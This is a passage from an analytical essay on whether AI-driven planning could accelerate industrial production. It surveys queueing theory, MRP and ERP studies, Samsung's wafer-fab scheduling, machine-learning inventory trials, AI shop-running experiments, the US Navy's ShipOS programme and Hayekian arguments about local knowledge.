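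This is encouraging for a ramp in a single product, such as a vaccine or one type of missile, but less so for an industrial explosion, in which most industries have to grow together and few can be deprived of materials. The successes are also weak evidence of how efficient the planning was, because Soviet tank production left civilians with severe shortages.

### Which failures faster calculation would have cured

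Faster calculation would have let Soviet planners finish revising their material balances, at least for broad groups of products. The Air Corps could have recomputed its needs in minutes each time the President changed the target. Planners could also have found many better ways to use existing machines, as Kantorovich did, and faster calculation might have saved the American plans that failed because of paperwork.

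AI planning would have helped somewhat against hoarding. A computer could compare each plant's steel use with that of similar plants and flag steelmakers that claimed to need 0.3 units of steel instead of 0.2. The Production Requirements Plan found excess stocks with much cruder checks. But if all the steelmakers exaggerated by the same amount, the comparison would show nothing unusual, and someone would have to weigh the steel in person. Whether AI managers would report honestly is a separate question that depends on their incentives.

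Faster calculation would have done little about the ratchet effect or soft budgets, because managers who hid capacity or ordered too much were responding sensibly to the rules. Planners could have promised to leave targets alone for several years, but this would have worked only if plant managers believed the promise.

American programmes stayed too large for most of 1942 mainly because the armed services resisted cuts, not because the arithmetic was slow. The War Production Board had a rough total in January, and it was clearly too high. The Army's programme came down by May, rose again in September and reached a realistic level only in November, after generals and admirals had defended their own programmes in repeated meetings. When Charles E. Wilson joined the board in September to take charge of production schedules, he had to fight the services over his authority to do so. With a more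 detailed forecast, the board might have won the argument for cuts a few weeks earlier, but someone would still have had to tell the Army that it could not have everything it had ordered.

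## What planning software has added to factory output

Planning is easier inside one factory than across a war economy, because one owner sets the priorities and can send somebody to count the stock. Firms have used computers to plan production since the 1960s, so their experience is a partial test of the claim that abundant AI planning would speed up production. If poor planning was holding factories back, their output should have risen noticeably once software did the planning.

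### Why jobs wait for machines

Suppose jobs arrive at a lathe in the pump factory and each takes an hour. If every job arrived on time and took exactly an hour, the lathe could be busy all day without any job waiting. In practice a casting comes late or a tool breaks, and jobs pile up. Engineers estimate the average wait with a standard approximation from queueing theory:

waiting time = *V* × *u* / (1 − *u*) × *t*

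Here *t* is the average processing time, *u* is the share of time the machine is busy, and *V* measures variability. *V* is the average of two numbers, one for how irregularly jobs arrive and one for how much their processing times vary. Each number is the standard deviation divided by the mean, then squared. *V* is zero if everything is perfectly regular, and about 1 if jobs arrive at random and vary a lot in length.

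| Share of time busy (*u*) | Wait for a one-hour job, *V* = 1 | Wait, *V* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | half an hour |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours | 9.5 hours |

The wait grows so fast because a busy machine has little idle time in which to catch up.

Better planning can reduce *V*, for example by releasing jobs to the lathe at even intervals. If a factory halves *V* while the lathe is busy 90% of the time, it can keep the same output and cut the wait from 9 hours to 4.5. Or it can keep the 9-hour wait and give the lathe more work. Then 0.5 × *u*/(1 − *u*) = 9, so *u* rises to about 94.7% and output rises by about 5%. Even a perfect plan could not raise output by more than 11%, because the lathe would then be busy all the time. A second shift could almost double output, if the factory could find the workers.

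Scheduling can add much more where the slowest machine is often idle or spends a lot of time switching between products. If the lathe is busy only 60% of the time, planning can raise its output by at most 67%. Or suppose the lathe needs half an hour to switch between two types of pump housing. In eight and a half hours it can finish six one-hour jobs if it alternates between the types, but eight if it does four of one and then four of the other. A foreman who groups the jobs therefore gets a third more from the same lathe. Once the slowest machine is fully occupied with useful work, its capacity limits output.

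### From convoys to parts lists

Operations research, the mathematical study of how to organise work, developed during the Second World War. British and American scientists calculated how large convoys should be and how deep depth charges should explode. Their work mostly helped the armed forces use the ships and planes they already had, so its success is weak evidence about factory output. In factories, the nearest equivalent was the kind of planning Sohler described at North American Aviation, where calculations sometimes saved the factory an assembly jig.

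In 1947 George Dantzig, who had worked on planning for the Army Air Forces, devised a practical way to solve linear programs, the kind of problem that Kantorovich had found in the plywood industry. Oil refineries soon used linear programming to choose their blends. It was less useful for deciding the order of jobs on a machine, because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of jobs. Ten jobs have 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Scheduling software therefore relies heavily on rules of thumb.

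Most factories first needed something simpler, a list of what to order and when. Material requirements planning (MRP) produces this list from a schedule of finished products, a parts list for each product, and stock records (de Estaba, 1980, thesis). Suppose a factory must assemble 100 pumps in week 10. Each pump needs two bearings, the factory has 40 in stock, and the supplier takes three weeks to deliver. The list would then include an order for 160 bearings in week 7.

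1. The program multiplies 100 pumps by two bearings and gets 200.
2. It subtracts the 40 in stock, which leaves 160 to order.
3. It counts back three weeks from week 10 and schedules the order for week 7.

A clerk could easily do this for one part, and a computer could do it for thousands of parts every week. The results depend heavily on how accurate the stock records are. If a pump has 50 different parts and each part's stock record has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 8%. If each record has a 99% chance of being right, it is about 60%.

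Basic MRP also uses a fixed lead time for each part, however busy the factory is. By the queueing formula, a one-hour job on the lathe takes 10 hours, including the wait, when the lathe is 90% busy, and 20 hours when it is 95% busy. A program that still allows 10 hours will give completion dates that are too early. If planners respond by entering a longer lead time, the program releases jobs sooner, which fills the floor with half-finished pumps without making the lathe any faster. Later versions added checks on capacity.

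Callerman and Heyl (1986), in *A Model for Material Requirements Planning Implementation*, refer to the "low overall success rate" of MRP and blame poor understanding and control of how firms introduced it.

### Scheduling around the bottleneck

Under the theory of constraints, which the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt popularised in the 1980s, managers find the slowest step, keep a small queue in front of it so that it never runs out of work, and release new jobs only as fast as it can process them. This takes much less data than MRP because only one machine needs a precise schedule.

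*Examining the theory of constraints* collected published results from more than eighty organisations and found statistically significant average improvements in lead times, punctuality and stock. But researchers who reviewed this literature searched extensively for failures and found none. No management method works every time, so the most likely explanation is that firms rarely publish their failures. Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner (2007) say that rigorous tests show that the method produces more output with less stock than rival methods, including MRP's successor. One of the five works they cite for this is an annotated bibliography, which could have the same bias.

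Samsung's programme in its Korean chip plants has much more detailed records. Chips are built up in layers on a silicon wafer, which returns to the same kinds of machine many times. The usual bottleneck is the stepper, a machine that prints the circuit pattern. At Samsung, each step of each product could run only on steppers that engineers had approved for it. At the end of 1995 the shortage of memory chips turned into a surplus, and prices were falling, so chips lost value while they waited.

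Under the conventional rule, a free machine took whichever batch was furthest behind schedule. According to *SLIM* (Leachman, Kang and Lin, 2020), a presentation named after the programme, this made machines change over between products too often, and the due dates became outdated as batches overtook one another or lost wafers to defects. The new software instead calculated how many wafers of each product should finish each step by the end of the shift, then assigned the wafers to machines with as few changeovers as possible.

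The programme also changed where wafers waited. Samsung kept most of them in front of the steppers that followed unreliable parts of the process, so that those steppers still had work if an earlier machine broke down. Other steps needed almost no queue, so the plant could hold fewer wafers in total without losing output.

Between 1996 and 1999, the time to make a memory chip fell from more than 80 days to less than 30, according to the journal article *SLIM*. Late deliveries fell from 30% to 4%. But the aim was to keep the same throughput with less work in process, and the published figures do not include any increase in the number of chips made.

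Holding less stock does have a one-time benefit for production. The average number of items in a factory equals the rate at which they leave multiplied by the average time each spends inside, a result known as Little's law. A plant that finishes 1,000 wafers a day holds 80,000 of them if each takes 80 days, and 30,000 if each takes 30. Cutting the time from 80 days to 30 therefore saves 50,000 new wafers, or 50 days' supply. This could matter a lot when a plant is trying to increase output and is short of materials.

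Samsung gained mainly by selling its chips earlier. A chip whose price falls by 30% a year sells for about 5% more if it is ready 50 days sooner. Leachman and his co-authors put the gain at $954 million on memory-chip sales of $21.9 billion, or 4.4%. This is probably too high. They assume that without the programme production would still have taken 80 days at the end of 2000, although their own targets allowed for production time to fall as a plant got used to a new chip. Leachman also managed the project. The presentation lists Samsung's rise from 18% to 34% of the market among the programme's effects, but many other things affected its market share.

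For a production ramp, faster learning might be worth more than the extra revenue. When engineers change an early step, they see the full effect only once the wafers are finished. If each change depends on the result of the last, they can try four or five changes a year when wafers take 80 days to finish, or twelve when they take 30. Leachman and colleagues report that the share of good chips rose faster, but give no figure.

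The first programme left room for more savings. More than twenty years later, *Samsung Uses Data-Driven Approach to Manage Work-in-Process of Bottlenecks in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reported that better targets for the queue at the bottleneck had cut average work in process by a further 35%.

### Average results across firms

Samsung is not a typical user of planning software. The operations research profession gives an annual prize, the Franz Edelman Award, for projects with large benefits, and a firm whose schedule made things worse has no reason to enter. Success stories also circulate about ordinary firms, such as Par Industries of Illinois. An article in the Journal of Management Information Systems mentions that the time a shop-floor order stayed open there fell from weeks to hours within a year of installing new software. To estimate the usual effect, researchers need samples that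 include firms with disappointing results.

The best studies of this kind are about enterprise resource planning (ERP), which grew out of MRP. ERP keeps a firm's orders, stock, production plans, accounts and staff records in one system, so that a new order can immediately change the production plan and trigger purchases from suppliers. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) used the American sales records of SAP, the largest ERP vendor, to identify about 350 firms that bought its system between 1986 and 1998. These firms were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than others.

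Better firms may have been more likely to buy the software, so Hitt and his co-authors also compared each buyer's productivity with its earlier level. Productivity rose by 3.6% during installation and then fell by 4.7%. The net fall of about 1% was too small to distinguish from chance, and the study had few observations from after installation. Firms that installed only the core manufacturing and finance parts were no more productive than firms without the software. Those that added the part for managing staff were 8% to 9% more productive, which may reflect wider changes in how they treated their workers.

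A typical system cost about $15 million and took 21 months to install, and firms waited 31 months on average before the benefits began. A company that ordered one at the start of a three-year expansion would have had little time left to benefit from it.

*Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2006) has better data on timing. It covers 623 large American firms from 1998 to 2005 and records separately when each firm bought its ERP software and when it started using it. Firms performed no differently when they bought the software. After they started using it, sales per employee were about 7% higher and stock turned over about 15% faster, but output for given amounts of labour, equipment and materials did not measurably change. The estimated change was −0.2%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points, so a small gain is possible.

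We would expect roughly this from the queueing formula if firms mostly used better planning to shorten queues. The productivity measure leaves out the stock a firm holds, so it would not include this benefit.

Advanced planning systems, which spread in the 1990s, dealt with one of MRP's main weaknesses by planning materials and machine capacity together, often with linear programming. Suppliers sold them as part of larger supply-chain management packages. In Aral and colleagues' data, firms that used such a package as well as ERP got about 8% more output from the same inputs than firms that had not yet switched on either, while firms with ERP alone got about 5% less. However, firms that were already doing well were more likely to buy the supply-chain package, and Aral and his co-authors think this is the best-supported explanation for the difference.

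Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) studied profits and stock returns after companies announced ERP and supply-chain projects. They found some improvement in profits after 186 ERP announcements, but none in stock returns. Both improved after 140 supply-chain announcements. Although some failures had attracted publicity, they found no lasting harm on average.

### Why planning systems failed

Hitt and colleagues list three companies whose software projects coincided with financial trouble, but the software was not necessarily the main cause. Hershey, the chocolate maker, installed SAP together with planning software from Manugistics and sales software from Siebel. The project ran three months late, and the company partly blamed it for missing its expected earnings by 10%. FoxMeyer, a $7 billion drug distributor, planned to spend $65 million on SAP, went bankrupt, and sued both SAP and its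 consultants, so it had a legal reason to blame them. Geneva Steel declared bankruptcy the day after its $8 million system went live, too soon for poor planning software to have been the cause.

Weak algorithms caused some of the trouble. MRP wrongly used fixed lead times, and Samsung's old dispatching rule chose the wrong batches even in a plant that tracked its wafers closely. But firms that bought the same SAP software had very different results, which suggests that data and working habits mattered more. This evidence is not conclusive, because an algorithm that suits one factory may not suit another.

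Some firms did not want to work the way the software required. The head of Allied Waste, which gave up on its SAP system, complained that SAP expected customers to change their business to fit the program. Samsung put much more effort into winning people over, requiring consensus on each solution and training 3,000 people to use the system. *Reducing Cycle Time at an IBM Wafer Fabrication Facility* describes a plant in San Jose where production slowed as the number of products grew. IBM introduced a new production control system along with new performance measures for operators and engineers. The new measures make sense because an operator judged on the number of finished wafers will prefer quick jobs, even when the schedule puts other jobs first.

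Staff are sometimes right to override a plan, for example when a lathe has broken down and the software's schedule still assumes it is running. Sales records show when a firm switched its software on, but not how often its staff overrode the plan or whether they were right to. Studies of average effects therefore cannot determine exactly how much of a poor result is due to the software and how much to the overrides.

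AI could probably help most with installation. Consultants accounted for about 60% of the cost of a typical ERP project, and software licences for 16%. If AI did most of the consultants' work of setting up and adapting the system, it could reduce the cost and perhaps much of the 21-month installation time. The firm would still have to count its stock and persuade its operators to follow the schedule.

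## AI in scheduling, logistics and supply chains since 2020

Since 2020, firms have begun to use machine learning for planning that older software left to people or to fixed formulas. The gains measured so far are mostly savings in planning hours, stock and costs, with little sign that firms are producing more finished goods. The best evidence comes from companies that gave a new system to some products or sites, preferably chosen at random, and compared them with others over the same months. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because other things may have changed too. Simulation results depend on how accurately the simulator represents real operations, and company statements tend to describe the best case.

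### Learning to schedule jobs

Suppose two jobs in the pump factory must each go through the lathe and then the drill.

| | Time on the lathe | Time on the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Job B | 4 hours | 1 hour |

If the foreman starts with job A, both jobs are finished after 6 hours, because the drill works on A while the lathe works on B. If he starts with B, they take 9 hours.

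A reinforcement learning program searches for a good order for jobs by trial and error in a simulated factory. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program picks one of the waiting jobs. At the end of the batch it gets a score, such as minus the number of hours the batch took. Over thousands of simulated batches, it adjusts itself to make the choices that led to good scores more likely. Training is slow, but the trained program picks each job in a fraction of a second, so a factory could reschedule as soon as a tool breaks.

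Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to schedule jobs in simulated factories. It beat the usual rules of thumb, even on problems larger than those in its training, though conventional solvers with enough time still found shorter schedules. The simulated jobs always took exactly as long as planned, whereas real factories have late castings and wrong stock records. And once a factory's slowest machine is busy all day, no schedule can increase the factory's output.

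### Deciding how much to order

Inventory systems choose quantities instead of sequences. Suppose the pump factory will need 80, 100 or 120 bearings next week, each equally likely. A leftover bearing costs $1 to keep, and a missing one costs $4 in lost work.

| Bearings ordered | Average cost of leftovers | Average cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| 100 | $6.70 | $26.70 | $33.30 |
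| 120 | $20 | $0 | $20 |

The factory should order 120, although it will need only 100 on average. A formula can solve this case. The problem gets much harder when delivery times are unpredictable, demand changes with the season and today's order affects what the factory should order next week. A learning system can train on this harder version by replaying past sales and deliveries and calculating what its orders would have cost.

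Online retailers have tested machine learning for inventory management in their own operations. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola et al., 2022) reports that a system trained on Amazon's historical data did better than standard methods in simulation and in real use. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi et al., 2023) describes a neural network trained at the Chinese retailer JD.com to imitate the orders that would have been best in hindsight. In a field experiment, the network substantially reduced both the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out.

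These results are stronger evidence than the scheduling simulations, but they come from retailers, which don't make the goods they order. Better ordering would raise a factory's output only if missing parts were stopping its machines. If assembly stood idle 4% of the time for lack of bearings, perfect ordering would raise output by about 4%.

### Language models that write optimisation programs

Many firms already own software that can solve linear programs, but few of their managers can write one. A language model can translate between managers and this software. If a manager asks what happens when castings arrive two weeks late, the model writes the change as code, a conventional solver finds the new best plan, and the model explains the result in ordinary language. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, built such a system at Microsoft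 and tried it on decisions about where to place servers for the company's cloud business.

The solver does the arithmetic, so most of the risk is in translating the requirements into a model. If a contract requires 60 pumps a week except during the August shutdown, and the model omits the exception, the solver will correctly conclude from that model that the plan is impossible, or it will schedule expensive overtime in August. A planner who knows the factory would probably notice the error, but a manager who relies on the system because he can't read the code might not.

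This could save planners a lot of time. It could also raise output if managers test more plans and find better ones, but we can't tell from the time saved whether they do.

### Agents that place the orders

Some newer systems place orders without a manager's approval. When several firms in a chain each order from the next, decisions that are sensible for each firm can add up to a bad result. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep two weeks' stock, and customers start buying 110 pumps a week instead of 100. Each firm replaces what it sold and brings its stock up to two weeks at its new rate of sales. The shop therefore orders 130 pumps, the wholesaler orders 190, and the factory has to make 370, although customers bought only 10 more than usual.

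| | Weekly orders received | Extra stock wanted | Order placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| Wholesaler | 130 | 60 | 190 |
| Factory, ordering parts | 190 | 180 | 370 |

A 10% rise in the shop's sales, from 100 to 110, has become an order for 3.7 times the usual number of parts. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, and business schools teach it with a simulation called the beer game. Cleverer agents might learn not to overreact, but ordinary software could work out a sensible order if the factory could see the shop's sales and know at once that demand was 110.

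In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs tested whether one language-model agent could run a simulated vending machine for months. The agent started with $500, emailed suppliers, set prices and paid a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often because it forgot an order or assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't. In a factory, one such mistake could stop the assembly line, so reliability may matter more than average performance.

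*Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the restocking. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers persuaded it to give discounts. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

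Later that year Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models and better records, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Making the agent check prices and delivery times before promising anything was one of the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as its manager, helped much less because it approved most requests for special treatment. The improvement therefore came partly from ordinary business procedures that a firm could also give a human buyer.

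Andon Labs' café also lost money under Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A café is harder to run than a shelf of snacks because fresh food spoils and staff must be paid even on slow days. These trials are more like case studies than experiments, since nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. They also provide little evidence about throughput, because the agents bought finished goods or sold what their staff could make by hand.

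### The US Navy's ShipOS

The US Navy is trying AI planning in shipbuilding, a much heavier industry. In December 2025 it announced ShipOS (Shipbuilding Operating System), which uses software from Palantir. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025), ShipOS will combine data from firms' planning systems, old databases and daily operations to find bottlenecks and warn of problems early. Keel, a metalworking firm that supplies the nuclear navy, describes the sum as "up to $448 million" for shipbuilders, shipyards and over 100 suppliers.

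The Navy's argument rests partly on the informational hypothesis. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports that Navy Secretary John Phelan said "fragmented data slows decisions" and that ShipOS would show shipyards, suppliers and Navy offices the same production problems in real time. Jason Potter, the Navy's acting head of acquisition, said Palantir was still working out what data the yards had, which was in "all different forms and all different systems".

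Potter's remarks come from Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025). *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS* also reports that the contract lasts two years and that much of Palantir's pay depends on measurable results, such as cutting a particular valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10. When the contract ends, the Navy wants the firms to find the tools useful enough to pay for on their own.

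The best-known claims come from two pilots. At Electric Boat, which builds submarines in Connecticut and Rhode Island, the time needed to plan a submarine schedule fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repairs submarines, material reviews went from taking weeks to taking under an hour. The U.S. Navy, reporting on its own programme, calls these results "transformative". It doesn't say whether the new schedules were better than the old ones or whether any work finished sooner.

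If Electric Boat made a new schedule every week, faster scheduling would save about 8,300 hours a year. American yards put nearly 29 million hours into submarine construction in 2026, according to *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026), so the saving would be about 0.03% of the total. Any large benefit would have to come from using the schedules differently. A yard that needs 160 hours to make a schedule may keep using an old one after a valve arrives late. If it could make a new one in ten minutes, it could move its welders to another section the same day.

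### Submarine output so far

ShipOS is mainly meant to speed up construction of nuclear submarines, including Virginia-class attack submarines. The Navy generally ordered two Virginia-class boats a year from 2011 to 2024, but the yards have never built them that fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026) says production reached close to 1.9 boats a year for about three years, then fell to between 1.1 and 1.2 from 2022. The Navy blames a shortage of workers, rework, late materials and problems with a longer version of the boat.

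Portal Obronny's *Anduril wchodzi do programu Virginia* repeated the same range in October 2026, but the Polish defence site took it from the Congressional Research Service, so it is not a new measurement. An Australian newspaper report, reproduced in HeadTopics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims*, gives a more recent figure. A Pentagon official and another person who knew the latest data said the rolling average was still 1.1 boats a year in the September quarter of 2026.

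Australia, which plans to buy some of these boats, disagrees. After the US Congressional Budget Office described the industry as struggling to meet demand, Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the rate was "absolutely increasing" (The Vanguard USA, *Marles Says CBO Is Wrong About AUKUS Submarine Sales*, 2026). The head of the Australian Submarine Agency put the increase in 2026 at 10%. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because a rate of 1.1 could be anything from 1.05 to 1.15 before rounding, so an increase of nearly 10% might not show.

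Either way, ShipOS could hardly have affected these figures yet. When Keel announced that it was one of the suppliers chosen for the first stage, it still had to connect its planning system to Palantir's software. The first Virginia-class boat took more than six years from the budget year in which the Navy ordered it to its entry into service in October 2004. Later boats may take less time, but the two that the Navy commissioned in early 2026 must have been almost complete when it announced ShipOS. Firms in Hitt and colleagues' study of planning software waited 31 months on average before the benefits began. On that schedule, the first benefits of ShipOS would appear around July 2028, after the two-year contract had ended.

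Counting deliveries over a short period would instead overstate how fast the yards build. Two more boats were due by about January 2027, which Gossrow notes would make four in 14 months. That rate, more than three a year, mostly reflects when the yards started those boats and how long each was delayed.

Working hours respond faster than deliveries. Submarine construction hours rose by about 30% in 2026, from 22 million the year before. The hours measure work done rather than submarines delivered, and some of them go into the larger Columbia-class missile submarines. The extra work may lead to more Virginia-class boats in a few years, but possibly fewer than the increase in hours suggests, because the yards have hired many people who are still learning.

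Repairs have already become faster. Submarines in maintenance ran a total of 1,400 days late in the 2024 fiscal year, 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026 up to November's report. Two-thirds of this improvement came before the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, and so before the Navy announced ShipOS. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes, credited stocks of spare parts and fewer administrative barriers for suppliers. Some of those barriers were coordination bottlenecks, so the faster repairs are some evidence that better organisation speeds up work, even without much help from AI.

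### How to tell whether ShipOS works

The Navy could learn most from the suppliers. It can't connect more than 100 firms on the same day, so it could choose at random which ones go first, then compare how late their parts arrive with how late parts arrive from firms still waiting. Each supplier makes many parts, so a useful difference might show within a year or two. The present contract gives weaker evidence, because a valve might arrive two months sooner only because the supplier bought a new machine.

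Too few submarines are finished each year to judge the effect of ShipOS by counting them. If ShipOS raised output by 10% from 1.1 boats a year, the Navy would get one extra boat every nine years. It would be better to measure how long each section of a submarine waits for parts and how many hours it takes to complete, using boats started after ShipOS is in general use. Researchers would have to allow for the workers' experience and for design changes.

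The Navy's target of two boats a year is not a good test of ShipOS either. *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026) puts the Navy's delivery goals in 2031 and 2032, and many other things will have changed by then. The government had already planned to spend about $9.8 billion on expanding submarine construction up to the 2028 fiscal year, more than twenty times the cost of ShipOS. The defence company Anduril also plans to start making submarine sections at a new plant in 2030. If output doubled, ShipOS might have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

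The supply chain also limits what software can do. About 70% of the critical suppliers are the only source of what they make, according to the Congressional Research Service. If one of them falls behind, the yard might learn of it months earlier through ShipOS, but it can't send the order elsewhere. It can only work on something else while it waits, or help the supplier catch up. If suppliers connected to ShipOS deliver sooner than the others and submarine sections still spend as long in the yard, late parts were probably not the binding constraint, and the Navy should look next at its welders and docks.

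## Local knowledge, tacit skill and sensing

ShipOS can combine only the facts that somebody in a shipyard has recorded. A welder may notice that one batch of plate warps more than usual, but no planner will know unless she reports it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners would always lack much of this kind of knowledge, which is probably the best-known reason to doubt that faster computing can replace local decisions.

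### What Hayek and Polanyi argued

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, distinguished scientific knowledge, which a group of experts can gather in one place, from "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that nobody is fully using, and spare stock that a firm could draw on when a delivery fails. People on the spot know these facts, which may change within hours. A central office could ask for reports, but to turn them into statistics it would have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, so a total of 200 tons of steel plate, for example, wouldn't show that half of it is in the wrong yard.

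Hayek thought economic problems arise only from change, because nobody needs a new plan while everything goes as expected. He argued that even after a factory is built, people must make new arrangements every day to keep goods arriving, as when one supplier steps in after another fails. He concluded that the people on the spot should decide, and that they can learn most of what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users cut back, whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

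Prices may convey local knowledge less well during a rapid expansion. Hayek accepted that they carry less information as they become more rigid, and the American government controlled many prices during the war. Officials then had to find out for themselves who needed copper most.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", a difficulty that better reporting would not solve. Economists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people can't fully put into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of riding a bicycle, where an explanation of steering and balance has little to do with the rider's skill.

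These arguments cover three obstacles, and each needs a different remedy.

| Obstacle | Example in the pump factory | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded a fact | The lathe has cut slightly oversize since Tuesday | A sensor or a quick measurement |
| Skilled people cannot explain what they do | A fitter can feel when a shaft is properly seated | Recording the fitter at work, or long practice |
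| Nobody can know the fact yet | How far a new casting will shrink as it cools | Making one |

When a fact doesn't exist until a trial produces it, AI can help only by reducing the number of trials or making each one more informative. If a die usually needs four trial pressings, one a week, and better predictions cut this to two, the factory saves two weeks. It still has to press at least one part to find out whether the prediction was right.

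### When headquarters should own the workshops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI could overturn Hayek's conclusion. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers who each run one asset, such as a workshop. Before production starts, all three put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what nearby suppliers can make. Afterwards they bargain over the output. A manager who owns his workshop can still use it if the bargaining fails, so he can expect a larger reward for his effort.

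The model divides the output as if the three parties arrived in random order and each received whatever its arrival added. A given manager arrives before headquarters in half of the orders and has to work alone. He arrives after headquarters but before the other manager in a sixth of them, and last in the remaining third.

Suppose a little more effort by the manager adds *v* to output when he works with headquarters and only his own workshop is available. If headquarters has both workshops to coordinate, the same effort adds λ*v*, where λ is at least 1. If he works alone in a workshop he owns, it adds α*v*, where α is between 0 and 1. The case in which everybody is present pays him the same whoever owns the workshops, so we can leave it out. His remaining reward for extra effort is

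λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both workshops

*v*/6 + α*v*/2 if each manager owns his own

The reward is larger under central ownership when

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager alone achieves 20% of what he achieves with headquarters, α is 0.2 and λ must exceed 1.6, which means coordination must raise the value of his extra effort by more than 60%. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the workshops, so central ownership produces more overall whenever this condition holds. Central ownership can also produce more when the condition fails, if headquarters' effort matters enough.

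This result assumes that headquarters can use a workshop without its manager. The model can represent Hayek's argument by assuming instead that each workshop is useless without its own manager's knowledge, which can't be transferred. If headquarters owns both workshops and reaches agreement with only one manager, the other workshop adds nothing, so the coordination gain disappears from the calculation. The managers have also lost the option of working alone, so local ownership produces more. If AI can turn the knowledge into something headquarters can own, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

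Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow for a headquarters that cannot keep track of everything. With *N* similar workshops, of which it can coordinate only *K*, central ownership wins if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten workshops and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten. So AI could strengthen the case for central ownership just by processing more information.

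They do not estimate λ or α for any industry. In a ramp λ could be high, because pump housings are worth little until the bearings arrive. But the model covers who owns assets and how hard people work, and an owner can still let a foreman decide which job to run next. In slides with the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) state the underlying principle as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." Firms could follow it by sending the foreman's knowledge to headquarters or, consistent with Hayek's argument, by giving the foreman an AI system as capable as the one at headquarters.

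### Whether AI makes local knowledge transferable

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much more knowledge transferable. It can read old records that people had no time to search, learn skills from recordings of experts, and find patterns that nobody knew, as programs have done with protein shapes. They also cite companies that centralised decisions with much weaker technology. In the 1980s a program at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out samples. From 1987 Walmart used a satellite network to follow sales in every store. But cookies and groceries are fairly easy to count, and a shop that bakes too few cookies can bake more within the hour.

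Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list several forces that favor local decisions. People are still more dexterous than machines, and they often cope better with rare situations for which there is little data. Messages take time to travel, so a machine that has to react within milliseconds can't wait for central instructions. The law may also require a human decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but they accept that local decisions may be better during turbulence, innovation or uncertainty.

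Knowledge can also move outwards from headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their paper, Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI could give local businesses this knowledge and make them more independent. The same could happen in a ramp when a new company joins. Ford, for example, needed what Consolidated's engineers knew about aluminium much more than Consolidated needed to know what happened at Willow Run.

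Some critics doubt that the important knowledge can be collected at all. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues that economic calculation means discovering what people would give up for something, which AI can't do unless people supply their preferences. Cosmos Institute adds that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until an entrepreneur takes a risk. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Thinking Machines, an AI company, sides with Hayek and says central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting.

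These objections are weaker in a ramp, where the customer has often already fixed the targets, but somebody still has to find out how to make the product.

Cosmos Institute also objects that all data reflect somebody's earlier decision about what to record, so a system trained on them may miss whatever that person thought unimportant. A factory might log a gearbox's temperature but not the smell that alerts an experienced mechanic. This would delay a ramp more than prevent it, because engineers can add a sensor once they discover what it should measure. A reader of the essay similarly argued that perfect central planning may be impossible, but present planning could still become ten times better.

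### What sensors and cameras record

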